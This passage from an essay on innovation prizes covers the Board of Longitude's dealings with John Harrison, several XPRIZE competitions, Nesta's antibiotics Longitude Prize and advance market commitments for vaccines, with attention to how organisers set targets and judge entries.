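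Maskelyne, one of the judges of Harrison's watch H4, had just published his guide to lunar distances and had told people in Barbados that his method was better than Harrison's. William Harrison objected to him as a judge, and the ship's captain agreed. As a compromise, Maskelyne and his colleague, Green, took turns to observe. After seven weeks H4 was off by 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 minutes of longitude, which was less than a third of the limit. In February 1765 the Board agreed unanimously that the watch had kept time well within the strictest requirement of the Act.

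The Board did not pay Harrison the £20,000. On its recommendation, Parliament passed a new Act in May 1765 that gave him half the money, less the £2,500, once he had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once other timekeepers of the same kind had performed as well. The Board then also required Harrison to hand over H4 and its drawings, take the watch apart in front of people it had chosen, answer their questions, demonstrate processes such as the tempering of springs, and give up his three earlier clocks.

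Harrison wrote back that he was suffering for "pinning my faith on an English Act of Parliament". He also complained that once he had taught strangers how to make the watch, he would have nothing left to bargain with, and they might still decide that he had not explained it properly. He walked out of one meeting, but in August he gave in and dismantled H4 before a committee of six that included three watchmakers. He received £7,500 in October.

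The Board published Harrison's drawings and explanation so that others could copy the watch. Gould, a naval officer who restored H4 to working order in the 1920s, thought the drawings hopelessly obscure and the text little better, and said that nobody could have built a timekeeper from them. The knowledge spread instead through Larcum Kendall, one of the watchmakers on the committee. The Board lent him H4, and Harrison advised and instructed him. Kendall delivered an excellent copy, now called K1, in January 1770. James Cook took it on his second voyage, which lasted three years and ran from the tropics to the Antarctic. Cook had been rather sceptical, but he came to call it "our never-failing guide" (quoted in Gould, 1995, *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century*).

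### Maskelyne's test

Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal in 1765, which made him a commissioner. The following year the Board sent him H4 to test at Greenwich. He ran it for two months in different positions, including on its edge and face down, then for ten months lying flat. Over the trial it gained an hour and ten minutes, or about 14 seconds a day. He concluded that sailors could not rely on the watch to keep longitude within one degree on a six-week voyage to the West Indies.

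The daily gain of fourteen seconds would produce an error of two and a half degrees in six weeks if a navigator ignored it, but he would subtract it. Harrison said the Board knew that he had been experimenting with H4 and had not had time to readjust it before he had to surrender it. He had also told the Board that the watch was not adjusted for positions it would never take at sea. He had designed the temperature correction to work between 42°F and 82°F, but at Greenwich the temperature ranged from freezing to over 100°F. Gould thought that Maskelyne's own figures, excluding those at extreme temperatures and in odd positions, showed that the watch was good enough for the Act. Maskelyne had tested H4 more severely than the Act required, but gave his verdict in the Act's terms of degrees and six-week voyages.

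Maskelyne's motives are harder to judge. MacTutor's account suggests that members of the Royal Society still hoped to win the money themselves. But Oikofuge, a blog reviewing two histories from the National Maritime Museum, points out that no evidence shows Maskelyne ever applied for a reward, even though he did much to make lunar distances usable. Gould, who sympathised with Harrison, called Maskelyne honourable and conscientious, while accepting that he preferred the lunar method and judged timekeepers severely. Modern American rules against judges with a personal or financial interest in a contestant might not have excluded him. He was committed to another solution, as experts often are, and the Board could have reduced the problem by having someone else run the test.

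### Did the Board move the target?

The popular version of the story comes from Dava Sobel's 1995 bestseller *Longitude*, in which astronomers keep changing the rules to deny John Harrison, a lone craftsman, his prize. The evidence for this version is fairly strong. The 1714 Act did not require oaths, drawings, surrendered clocks or copies, and the Board needed a new Act of Parliament to impose them. Lord Sandwich, then First Lord of the Admiralty, had already admitted that Harrison could not meet an earlier set of demands, made under an Act of 1763.

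Historians who have studied the Board's whole history judge it less harshly. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) argues that it only became a standing institution in the 1760s, largely because it had to work out how to test and judge H4 and two astronomical schemes. Before then, the commissioners had supported Harrison generously, giving him £3,250 over 24 years. That income would have put him among the top few per cent of earners, although he had to buy tools and materials out of it. William Harrison conceded, in a letter that Royal Museums Greenwich quotes, that he and his father had no trouble with the Board until about 1761. AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025) adds that failure and fraud were common among the inventors and promoters of the time, which gave officials good reason to be suspicious.

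On this reading, Harrison thought the competition was to make one watch that passed one test, but the Act asked for a method that hundreds of ships could use. A watch that only one elderly man could make, by a process he would not reveal, was not such a method. The later career of Thomas Mudge, another member of the 1765 committee, suggests that the worry was justified. Maskelyne reported that Mudge's first timekeeper was more accurate than any he had tested before. But when Mudge's son hired other workmen to make the design, none of their clocks came close to the originals, and the son lost a good deal of money.

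The Board was probably right that the Act's aim required a device a second craftsman could build, but it decided this too late. The Act gave Harrison a numerical target for accuracy but otherwise asked only that the method be "practicable and useful", and he learned what those words meant after he had exceeded the target. If Parliament had stated the requirement in 1714, he could have trained another craftsman while he was working on the device.

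The Board's position also weakened as evidence came in. K1 had shown by 1770 that another maker could reproduce H4, yet the Board would not count it towards Harrison's reward. It insisted that he make two more timekeepers himself, although he was in his late seventies and his sight was failing. He finished one, H5, which King George III had tested at his private observatory. Its total error after ten weeks was 4½ seconds, but the Board refused to consider the result because the trial had not followed the official procedure. By this point the Board was enforcing the letter of its rules against a man with a good claim to have met their purpose.

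Harrison petitioned the House of Commons in 1772 with the King's support, and in 1773 Parliament gave him £8,750. With the £10,000 he already had, this left him £1,250 short of the £20,000 reward, because Parliament counted some of his earlier grants as part of it.

| Recipient | Payment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| John Harrison | £3,250 in instalments, 1737–61 | To develop his clocks |
| John Harrison | £2,500 after the Jamaica voyage | An advance on any later reward |
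| John Harrison | £7,500 in 1765 | For explaining and surrendering H4 |
| John Harrison | £8,750 in 1773 | Awarded by Parliament |
| Tobias Mayer's widow | £3,000 | For his lunar tables |
| Leonhard Euler, mathematician | £300 | For his work on the moon's orbit |
| Larcum Kendall | £450, £200 and £100 | For K1 and two simpler timekeepers |
| Thomas Mudge | £500, then £2,500 from Parliament | For his timekeepers |

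Oikofuge gives Harrison's total as £23,065, which presumably includes some smaller payments. That is about seven times what Mayer's widow and Euler received together, so it is hard to argue that the system favoured astronomers financially. Schaffer (2014), in *Chronometers, charts, charisma*, notes that the Act provided for rewards, often as compensation for costs, and that people at the time barely used the phrase "Longitude Prize", which is now the name of a competition on antimicrobial resistance.

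### Instalments, patents and cheaper clocks

The Longitude Act is an odd example of a pure inducement prize because the commissioners paid Harrison in instalments. For most of his career he lived on what would now be called a grant. Spain had also paid inventors in advance. Philip III offered a large pension for a solution in 1598, and his officials advanced money to people working on the problem with little enquiry into their schemes, but got no solution. The British commissioners usually asked for evidence first, and when they began to pay Harrison he had a working clock and the support of Halley and Graham.

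Diane Burton and Tom Nicholas used data on the inventors of marine chronometers, as these timekeepers came to be called, to study the effect of these payments. The working paper, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude* (Nicholas, 2015), finds that the timing of the Board's progress payments had no systematic influence on how many inventors entered the field or took out patents. Inventors patented a great deal anyway, and even more after the Board closed in 1828, as they refined the chronometer step by step. The published version, *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017), puts more weight on what the rewards achieved. It finds that the prize attracted key inventors, the progress payments helped to finance research, and patents encouraged disclosure.

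The two versions are compatible, because a payment could keep Harrison working without persuading anyone else to enter. The finding on patents also fits the theory that a prize should reward the features a judge can measure and a patent should reward the rest. In practice, though, the Board generally refused to support schemes that their inventors had already patented.

The Board tried to bring the price down. Kendall's K1 cost £450. When the Board asked him to train others to make copies, he refused, saying it would be many years before anyone could make them for even £200 each unless somebody simplified the mechanism. The Board asked him to leave out inessential parts. He made one timekeeper for £200 and another for £100, and neither was as good as K1. Among other things, he had removed a device Harrison used to keep the driving force even.

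In 1774 Parliament replaced the earlier legislation with an Act that specified much of what the 1714 Act had left out. To earn up to £10,000, an inventor had to submit at least two timekeepers of the same construction for a year's trial at Greenwich, followed by voyages around Britain and elsewhere, and then explain the design and hand over the machines. The accuracy limits were the same, but a timekeeper now had to stay within them for six months, about four times as long as before. Maskelyne, who helped to draft the Act, reportedly joked that he had given the mechanics a bone that would crack their teeth. The commissioners had made the target clearer, but also so hard to meet that inventors had little chance of winning the full sum.

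Cheaper chronometers eventually came from designs other than Harrison's. Harrison corrected for temperature by adjusting the spring that controls the balance, the swinging wheel that sets a watch's beat. In France, Pierre Le Roy built the correction into the balance itself, which Harrison came to think was the better place for it. The London makers John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed simpler mechanisms along similar lines, and Arnold set up a factory. *Time Trials* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chronometer began to stabilise as a technology over the five decades after the Harrison affair. So H4 proved that a sea watch was possible, but the mechanism the Board had fought to make public was already close to obsolete.

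### What happened at sea

Ships ended up using both watches and lunar observations. On Cook's voyages, Schaffer explains, the navigator used dead reckoning from day to day, took a fix with the watch every few weeks, and periodically observed the moon to reset the watch. Only an astronomical method could recover the time if a watch stopped in mid-ocean, but the navigator could use the watch when cloud hid the moon. Newton had already said that clocks alone would not be enough. The Act allowed rewards for more than one method, but the voyage test examined each method separately, as though a ship would have to depend on it alone.

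The Act's larger omission was charts. A captain who knows his exact longitude can still hit a reef if his chart shows it in the wrong place. Oikofuge, citing Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt's *Finding Longitude*, reports that shipping losses had not fallen by the end of the eighteenth century, even though sailors by then had both timekeepers and lunar tables. Safety improved in the nineteenth century, when surveyors used the new methods to draw accurate charts. The Board did eventually support surveying voyages, but the 1714 Act offered no reward for better charts.

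The Act did better on speed and trade, Parliament's other aims. In *Solving the longitude puzzle*, Miotto and Pascali (2025) compare sea regions where the weather made a chronometer more or less useful. They argue that the chronometer significantly changed the routes ships took across the oceans, and that these changes affected the growth of the British Empire and the location of cities outside Europe. This doesn't show how much of the chronometer's effect was due to the reward, since Le Roy solved the same problem in France at almost the same time.

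## What have XPRIZE and other modern technology prizes obtained?

Unlike the Board of Longitude, which made up many of its rules as it went along, modern organisers publish long rulebooks and set deadlines a few years away. Anyone can therefore compare what they asked for with what people were using five or ten years later. The best-known organiser is the XPRIZE Foundation, which Peter Diamandis set up in the 1990s after reading about Lindbergh and the Orteig prize.

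### Ansari XPRIZE: a private spacecraft

In May 1996 Diamandis offered $10 million for a private spacecraft. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the foundation hoped private companies would build a space travel industry, and that the average person might then spend a weekend in space. The prize required only that a privately funded craft carry three adults to a height of 100 kilometres, land intact and repeat the trip within two weeks.

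The rule that the same craft had to fly twice within two weeks was a good proxy for low ticket prices. Nobody could check those prices in advance, but judges could easily check the flight dates, and a craft that engineers have to rebuild after every flight can never be cheap.

According to Scientific American's *How the Ansari X Prize Altered the Trajectory of Human Spaceflight*, the foundation announced the prize before it had the money and found no backer until 2002, when the technology entrepreneur Anousheh Ansari stepped in. Her family paid for an insurance policy that would cover the prize if anyone won it before the end of 2004.

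The prize was won three months before the deadline, so the insurer had to pay. The winner was Mojave Aerospace Ventures, led by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan and financed by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Its craft, SpaceShipOne, made the two flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004, according to NASA's *SpaceShipOne Wins X-Prize* (2004), and the second reached about 112 kilometres. The rules required at least one person aboard plus the equivalent weight of two others, as The Seattle Times' *Houston, we have a winner* (2004) explained. That was sensible, since a prize shouldn't require anyone to risk three lives, but it meant that the winner had not yet carried a passenger.

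Richard Branson licensed the technology for a new company, Virgin Galactic. According to AVweb's *SpaceShipOne, Ansari X Prize Winner*, the company planned to sell $200,000 tickets on a fleet of safer craft within three years. In 2014 one of its craft broke up on a test flight and the copilot died, according to AFP's *After long wait, Virgin Galactic begins commercial spaceflights* (2023). The first commercial flight took place in June 2023, almost nineteen years after the prize. It reached 85 kilometres, according to *Virgin Galactic aces its 1st-ever commercial launch of suborbital space plane*, which is below the 100 kilometres the Ansari XPRIZE required. About 800 people were then on the waiting list and had paid between $250,000 and $450,000 each, according to DW's *Virgin Galactic completes first commercial 'space flight'*.

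XPRIZE is generous in crediting the competition with a new $2 billion private space industry. Blue Origin, which had sent 32 people into space by June 2023, did not compete, and neither did SpaceX, whose business in orbit grew largely out of NASA contracts. The prize did show that a small private team could reach space, and Virgin Galactic came directly from it. But the target did not cover the slow part, which was making a larger craft safe enough to carry paying passengers repeatedly.

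### Progressive Automotive XPRIZE: a car that does 100 miles per gallon

The Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, named after the insurer that sponsored it, offered $10 million for cars that could travel at least 100 miles on the energy in a US gallon of petrol, about 33.7 kilowatt-hours. This measure, called miles per gallon equivalent (MPGe), lets judges compare petrol and electric cars.

The Automotive X Prize was meant to produce efficient cars that ordinary drivers would buy. The organisers knew that a fuel-economy target alone would not achieve this, so they also set requirements for range, acceleration and seating, and asked each team for a business plan for making the car in volume. In September 2010 they paid $5 million to Edison2, whose four-seat car weighed less than 400 kilograms and ran mostly on ethanol. The makers of two electric two-seaters received $2.5 million each.

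Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, used the competition to test what economists and policymakers believed about prizes. According to MIT News, they studied the competition's objectives, design and performance with the foundation's permission. Practice departed from theory in several ways. Economic models usually assume that the funder can easily write the specification, but the organisers found it complicated. Models also tend to treat the cash as the incentive, which did not describe the teams well. Finally, theory had little to offer on how to run the contest once it had started. Michael Burstein and Fiona Murray addressed this last gap in a further case study of the same prize, summarised in *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014). They describe a prize as an institution that has to manage uncertainty for years.

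None of the winning designs was in volume production five years later. Nissan began selling the Leaf, a five-seat electric car, within three months of the award and had sold half a million by 2020. The US government rated the Leaf at 99 MPGe, though this figure is not strictly comparable with the contest's because the tests differed. The Leaf could not have won anyway, because its range of about 73 miles was shorter than the contest required.

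This is a clear case of the multitask problem, even though the organisers had anticipated it. A team that wants a very high MPGe makes the car very light and narrow, which most drivers do not want. Minimum requirements for seats and acceleration reduce the problem but cannot remove it, because a car can meet them all and still have few buyers.

### Google Lunar XPRIZE: a landing on the moon

To stimulate private lunar missions, XPRIZE and Google offered $20 million on 13 September 2007 to the first private team to land a craft on the moon, move it 500 metres and send back images and data. The second team to do it would get $5 million, and the rest of the $30 million fund was for bonuses and milestones.

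The organisers extended the deadline at least three times, according to Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. Foust explains in *Eyes no longer on the prize* that the last version required teams to launch by the end of 2017 and finish their missions by 31 March 2018. The foundation later dropped the launch deadline but kept the March one. In January 2018 it announced that none of the five finalists would attempt a launch in time and that the grand prize would go unclaimed. It had already paid out more than $5 million for milestones, according to CBS News' *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner*.

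In the same statement, XPRIZE said the "ultimate goal" was to catalyse the commercial space industry. It is hard to fail at a goal this broad, because any private activity in space counts towards it.

SpaceIL, an Israeli finalist, crashed its lander on the moon in April 2019. The Japanese company ispace, which had run the finalist Hakuto, crashed landers in April 2023 and June 2025. Astrobotic, an American company that had left the competition before the final stage, launched a lander in January 2024, but it leaked fuel and never reached the moon. The prize left behind several companies with the skill to try, but none of these attempts succeeded. Intuitive Machines landed the first private spacecraft to reach the surface in working order in February 2024, though it tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed one upright in March 2025. Neither company had entered the competition, and both were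 carrying instruments for NASA under contract.

Money explains much of this. SpaceIL's mission cost about $100 million, and NASA paid Firefly roughly the same for its delivery, five times the XPRIZE. A prize does not have to cover the winner's costs if there are other customers, but in 2007 there were almost none for a trip to the moon. XPRIZE listed fundraising first among the teams' difficulties. Once NASA became a paying customer, companies could raise the money.

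### Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE: a home diagnostic device

XPRIZE launched the Tricorder XPRIZE in 2012 with $10 million from the Qualcomm Foundation. Teams had to build a portable device that people could use to diagnose 13 medical conditions without a doctor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Race to Build a Real-Life Version of the “Star Trek” Tricorder*, the organisers chose conditions that doctors often catch too late, so that people would not wait and get sicker. They planned to test the finalists' prototypes on real patients.

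Strictly speaking, nobody won. Both leading teams exceeded the requirements for ease of use but only "nearly met" the benchmarks for diagnosis, according to an XPRIZE announcement that Lobner quotes. Qualcomm (2017) instead claimed that the two teams' combined efforts had exceeded the diagnosis benchmarks. XPRIZE's version is more credible, because XPRIZE ran the contest and paid out much less than the full purse. In effect, it turned a threshold prize into a ranked contest, giving $2.6 million to Final Frontier Medical Devices, a family team from Pennsylvania, and $1 million to Dynamical Biomarkers Group from Taiwan (XPRIZE, 2017).

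That was probably the right decision, since the prototypes were good and the benchmarks were a guess. But it would be a bad habit, because once teams expect a payment for coming close, they can no longer tell from the published benchmarks how good a device has to be.

Comstock reported in *The Qualcomm Tricorder X Prize has its winner* that the foundation promised to keep helping the finalists bring their devices to market. XPRIZE's page on the prize's impact now lists $5.3 million of clinical testing since the award and a device that can diagnose 34 conditions, but it does not give the number of people who use such a device.

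The figure of 34 conditions is also a poor guide to whether the device would help. Suppose a home device gives a healthy person a false alarm for each condition 5 per cent of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance that a healthy user gets at least one false alarm is then about 49 per cent with 13 conditions (1 − 0.95¹³) and about 83 per cent with 34. Each extra condition sends more healthy people to the doctor, so a device meant to reduce clinic visits could easily increase them.

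### Archon Genomics XPRIZE: 100 human genomes

XPRIZE announced its second competition, for sequencing DNA, on 4 October 2006, exactly two years after SpaceShipOne's winning flight. The X Prize Foundation said it would revolutionise personalised medicine, in which doctors choose treatments according to a patient's genes. According to XPRIZE, the cost limit was at first $10,000 per genome. It was far lower by the time teams were signing up in 2011. Wyss Institute's *Competition in 2013 Could Signal Dawn of New Era of Personalized Medicine* describes a contest to sequence the genomes of 100 people aged 100 or over for $1,000 or less each.

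XPRIZE's *Outpaced by innovation* gives the strict accuracy requirement as one error per million bases (the chemical letters of DNA), with 98 per cent of the genome complete. A human genome has about three billion bases, so a winning sequence could contain about 3,000 errors and leave 60 million bases unread.

Only two teams signed up, according to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*. In August 2013, two weeks before the contest was due to begin, Diamandis cancelled it. The foundation had never cancelled a contest before. He explained in HuffPost's *Outpaced by Innovation* that companies were already making sequencing faster and cheaper without the prize. In a passage Arrison quotes, he added that an XPRIZE can fail because the finish line is too hard to reach, or because "we did not make it hard enough".

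The target was hard to choose because its difficulty depended on how fast the cost of sequencing would fall, which nobody knew at the time. Sequencing a human genome cost about $10 million in 2006, so a limit of $10,000 required a thousandfold reduction, or about ten halvings. If the cost had halved every two years, as the cost of computing roughly did for decades, it would have reached $10,000 in about 2026. It halved about every six months instead, and reached $10,000 in 2011.

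The market had only partly overtaken the competition. It had passed the original price target, but sequencers on sale in 2013 were still only "inching towards" the competition's goals, according to LabCritics' *Genomics XPRIZE Becomes a Victim of Innovation*. Companies were not already racing to meet the accuracy requirement, which came closest to what a doctor would need. XPRIZE could have kept that requirement and dropped the price target.

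By 2018, five years after the cancellation, sequencing a genome cost about $1,000 and the English health service had finished a project to sequence 100,000 genomes, so progress toward the prize's aim had continued without it. The foundation did leave behind two useful results, cell lines that preserve the DNA of more than 100 centenarians and a protocol for checking the quality of a whole genome sequence, which Diamandis called the industry's first.

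### XPRIZE Carbon Removal: 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

XPRIZE Carbon Removal paid out $100 million from the Musk Foundation, the largest sum in the history of such competitions. XPRIZE (2025) says it sought solutions that could durably remove gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide a year from the air and oceans. The target for the final year of the four-year contest was to remove more than 1,000 net tonnes, a millionth of one gigatonne.

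More than 1,300 teams from 88 countries took part in XPRIZE Carbon Removal, according to Webber's *Elon Musk-backed XPRIZE just doled out $100 million to carbon-removal startups* (2025). Mati Carbon won the $50 million grand prize in April 2025. It was one of only four finalists to pass 1,000 tonnes of carbon removal, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School Alumnus’ Company Wins XPRIZE in Carbon Removal*, although six teams received awards in the final round.

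Mati Carbon spreads crushed basalt, a volcanic rock, on small farms. Rainwater that has absorbed carbon dioxide forms a weak acid, which dissolves the rock and releases calcium and magnesium. The carbon ends up as dissolved bicarbonate, which washes into rivers and then the sea, so nobody can weigh it directly. Mati Carbon's chief executive, Shantanu Agarwal, told JPT that the company estimates the amount from laboratory tests on soil samples, using a model that tracks how much calcium and magnesium the rock has released.

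Each atom of calcium (atomic weight 40) balances two bicarbonate ions, which hold the equivalent of two molecules of carbon dioxide (molecular weight 44 each). A tonne of dissolved calcium therefore represents up to 88 ÷ 40 = 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The target is in "net" tonnes because the company has to subtract the emissions from quarrying, grinding and transporting the rock.

The errors come from chemistry that the calculation leaves out. Nitrogen fertiliser can produce nitric acid in the soil, and if that acid dissolves the basalt, calcium still disappears from the samples but no carbon is removed from the air. Clay may also hold on to some of the calcium before it reaches a river. Other entrants had simpler measurements to make. The runner-up, NetZero, received $15 million for turning crop waste such as coffee husks into biochar, a kind of charcoal, according to the NE Herald.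 NetZero can weigh its biochar, though it still has to estimate how long the soil will hold the carbon. The tonnages from different teams were therefore not fully comparable.

The judges, who were experts in the field, considered both how many tonnes each team removed and whether it could expand at a reasonable cost, according to Energy Connects' *Musk Foundation-Backed XPRIZE Awards $100 Million for Carbon Removal*. XPRIZE explained its choice of Mati Carbon by praising the company's monitoring as scientifically rigorous and saying that the judges had the "highest confidence" that the method could grow. NYSE's *Mati Carbon is the grand prize winner of the XPRIZE Carbon Removal* (2025) reproduces these remarks. So the judges assessed how well each team measured its removals as well as the amount it reported.

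This design is better than a pure threshold or a pure ranking. The 1,000-tonne minimum ruled out teams that had only a promising idea, and no team could win simply by claiming the most tonnes, which would have rewarded the team with the most optimistic model. But the result depends on the judges' forecast of which method will grow, which nobody can check until about 2030.

### Longitude Prize: a test to save antibiotics

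In 2014, three hundred years after the Longitude Act, the British innovation charity Nesta launched a new competition called the Longitude Prize, which its offshoot Challenge Works later ran. The public voted for antibiotics as the subject, from a list of six that included dementia and clean water. The more antibiotics people take, the more bacteria become resistant to them, and doctors often prescribe them for infections that the drugs cannot cure. Longitude Prize's *Prize Rules* (2014) offered £8 million for a test that would help "conserve antibiotics for future generations".

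Only one of the eight criteria in the rules set a fixed number, requiring the test to give a result less than 30 minutes after sampling began. Nesta set no minimum accuracy, because a tolerable error rate depends on the infection. The test had to cost less than any comparable test and, where feasible, less than the treatment it might make unnecessary, which in India could mean less than £1. It had to work without mains electricity. It also had to rule out unnecessary antibiotics, identify an effective one, or both.

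The Longitude Prize was due to close at the end of 2019, but Nesta extended it to September 2022. Five months before the new deadline, Longitude Prize's *AMR diagnostics* (2022) announced that if no entry met the 30-minute limit, the judges would consider tests that took up to 60 minutes. On 12 June 2024 the prize went to the PA-100, a urine infection test from the Swedish company Sysmex Astrego. Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024) reports that the test detects bacteria in 15 minutes and gives the full result in 45, compared with the usual two or three days. It would therefore not have won under the original 30-minute limit.

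The machine traps single bacteria in tiny channels, exposes them to five antibiotics, and uses a microscope to see which drugs stop them growing. *Point of care antimicrobial susceptibility testing*, a 2026 review, calls it the only approved device on the market that tests bacteria this way near the patient. The prize seems to have helped. The team came from a university laboratory that studied how bacteria work, and entering the competition in 2015 turned it towards making a product, according to the organisers' own account, *Sysmex Astrego AB* (Longitude Prize on AMR).

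It is unclear whether the machine conserves antibiotics. A year before the award, NICE's *Point-of-care tests for urinary tract infections to improve antimicrobial prescribing* (2023) decided against recommending it for early routine use. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments and devices, wanted more evidence on accuracy and had found no data on how such rapid tests affect prescribing. One of its experts pointed out that even a 40-minute result arrives after the appointment has ended, though others thought a text message would solve this. NICE also looked at an older, overnight test, for which two randomised trials had found no significant difference in overall antibiotic use.

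The first study of the PA-100's effect on prescribing appeared in May 2026. Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription*, analysed 199 urine samples from women at a Madrid health centre. Whether the doctor saw a PA-100 result depended on whether the patient's identity number was odd or even. Of the infections the machine confirmed, 21.5 per cent tested resistant to fosfomycin, the drug that local guidelines recommend. Doctors who saw the results prescribed fosfomycin for 37.7 per cent of patients, compared with 65.9 per cent in the other group. They switched mainly to nitrofurantoin, another old drug.

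The doctors did not clearly prescribe fewer antibiotics, though. The overall prescribing rate fell by more than 10 per cent, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. In the group with results, 16 of the 43 patients who received fosfomycin had tested negative for bacteria. This looks like the kind of habit the prize was supposed to change, but the doctors had a good reason for it, because the machine misses some infections. *Bacteriuria and phenotypic antimicrobial susceptibility testing in 45 min*, the machine's first clinical evaluation, found that it detected 84 per cent of infections and correctly cleared 99.4 per cent of samples without one. If 60 of every 100 women with symptoms have an infection, the machine finds about 50 of them, misses 10 and correctly clears nearly all of the other 40, so about one in five women with a negative result is infected. *Real-world evaluation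 of a rapid point-of-care urine analyser Sysmex PA-100* (Murphy, Outteridge and colleagues, 2026), a small study at a London clinic, found an even lower detection rate of 64 per cent, although its 22 samples included some that the machine is not meant for.

The rules allowed a test either to rule out unnecessary antibiotics or to identify the right one, and the PA-100 is much better at choosing a drug than at showing that a patient needs none. Choosing the right drug still serves the prize's aim, because an antibiotic that doesn't work encourages resistance without curing the patient. But Martínez-Berganza Asensio and colleagues did not follow up the patients to see whether the new prescriptions worked, and they note that nobody has yet linked tests like this to lower rates of resistance.

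### Guessing the level and testing for use

| Prize | Level the organisers chose | What happened to it | What they required about use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 100 km, twice in two weeks | One team reached it after eight years | Nothing |
| Automotive | 100 MPGe | Three cars won; a mass-market car came within one MPGe the same year | Minimum comforts and a business plan |
| Google Lunar | A landing and a 500-metre drive | No team launched, despite several extensions | Nothing |
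| Tricorder | Accurate diagnosis of 13 conditions | Two teams came close and received part of the money | A test of user experience |
| Archon | $10,000 per genome, later $1,000 | The market passed the first limit, and XPRIZE cancelled | Nothing |
| Carbon Removal | 1,000 net tonnes in a year | Four finalists passed it | The judges' view of whether the method could expand |
| Longitude (antibiotics) | A result within 30 minutes | The winner took 45, under a relaxed limit | A business plan and research on whether people would use it |

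In every case the organisers set the level by guessing how fast a technology would improve, and they often had to change the level or the deadline. Organisers can change a target fairly. The original rules of the antibiotics prize said that the criteria might be refined. The organisers announced the relaxed limit before the final deadline and applied it only if nobody met the strict one, so a team that had worked for years to get below 30 minutes lost nothing. The Board of Longitude added its requirements after Harrison had performed. XPRIZE was harder on the genomics teams when it cut the price limit to a tenth after five years, which may be partly why only two of them signed up.

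A target can also be precise but measure the wrong thing. A 30-minute limit is too long for a British GP's appointment, which lasts about ten minutes, so a 30-minute result has much the same problem as a 45-minute one. The 2014 rules partly allowed for this. They stated that many tests would have to be much faster to be clinically useful, and they allowed the prize to be withheld from a test that was too slow for its setting.

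None of the competitions made payment depend on people using the product, for practical reasons. Adoption takes years and depends on regulators, hospitals and customers whom contestants don't control. Small teams also need the money before they can sell anything. The antibiotics prize required a finished prototype ready for clinical trials, so a winner could not yet have shown that the product changed what doctors did.

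An organiser could avoid this by holding back part of the money. Suppose Nesta had paid £6 million for the prototype and kept £2 million for the first test shown in an independent trial to make doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics. The winner would then have had a reason to work on the machine's weakness, which is that doctors can't trust a negative result. The Madrid study came close to an answer with 199 samples, so a trial several times larger might have settled it.

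## How can a buyer specify a vaccine before it exists?

Organisers of the modern technology prizes paid for a working prototype, with no guarantee that people would use it. With an advance market commitment (AMC), the funder pays only when somebody orders the finished product, so it doesn't have to specify everything that would make the product useful. Donors first tried this on a large scale in 2009, with a $1.5 billion scheme to buy pneumonia vaccine for poor countries.

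### A subsidy in return for a low price

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect poor countries. Drug companies neglect these diseases partly because the patients have little money. The companies also fear hold-up, in which a buyer forces the price down after the seller has invested.

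Suppose a malaria vaccine would cost $400 million to develop and $2 a dose to make, and an aid agency sincerely promises to pay $6 a dose. Once the company has spent the $400 million, the agency can offer $2.10 instead, and the company will accept because a tiny profit on each dose is better than none. The agency has good reason to do this, since the money it saves would buy other medicines. A company that foresees this won't develop the vaccine.

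In an AMC, donors commit the money in a binding agreement before the company invests. In this example, they could promise to add $4 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses, which would repay the $400 million. In return, the company agrees to keep selling the vaccine at close to its production cost after the fund runs out. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that the top-up encourages research, while the capped price avoids the deadweight loss that patents cause. The donors pay nothing if every company fails. Kremer and colleagues see AMCs as a supplement to push funding.

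### The co-payment as a market test

A country that wants the vaccine has to pay a small part of the price, called the co-payment, which was about 20 cents a dose in the pneumonia scheme. If no health ministry will pay it, the donors keep their money. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, call the co-payment a "kill switch" for products that meet the specification but do little for the people meant to use them.

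This protects donors against problems nobody thought to cover in the target product profile. A malaria vaccine might meet every requirement in the profile but cause a fever that frightens parents away. The disease might also disappear. Kremer and colleagues give the example of scientists wiping out malaria-carrying mosquitoes by genetic modification. In either case, the sponsor of a threshold prize would still have to pay the winner.

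The test is fairly weak, though. A ministry that pays 20 cents towards a $7 vaccine will reject it only if it thinks the vaccine is worth less than 20 cents, after allowing for the cost of giving the injections. A larger co-payment would be a better test but would also discourage countries from buying good vaccines. Kremer and colleagues estimate that abolishing the pilot's co-payment would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinations by about 5 per cent. India alone could have raised the number by 53 per cent, but it did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. It is impossible to know whether India would have started sooner or more widely without the 20-cent co-payment.

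### Distant and close targets

A product that nobody has invented faces different obstacles from one that is almost ready for sale. Kremer and colleagues call the first a technologically distant target and the second a technologically close one.

The obstacle to a distant target is research. Donors know little about which approach will work, so it makes sense to offer everyone the same reward. That reward has to be large enough to pay for the research as well as the factories. Donors also write the specification before they see the product, which makes the co-payment especially useful. But the company may not yet know its own production costs much better than donors do, so it has less of an advantage in price negotiations.

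When the target is close, companies have already spent most of the research money, and the obstacle is factory capacity. A company that expects poor countries to bargain hard will build a factory just large enough for its richer customers. Donors can use clinical trial results to describe the vaccine they want quite accurately, but they are at a disadvantage on price because by then only the company knows what a dose costs to make.

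### The pneumococcal specification

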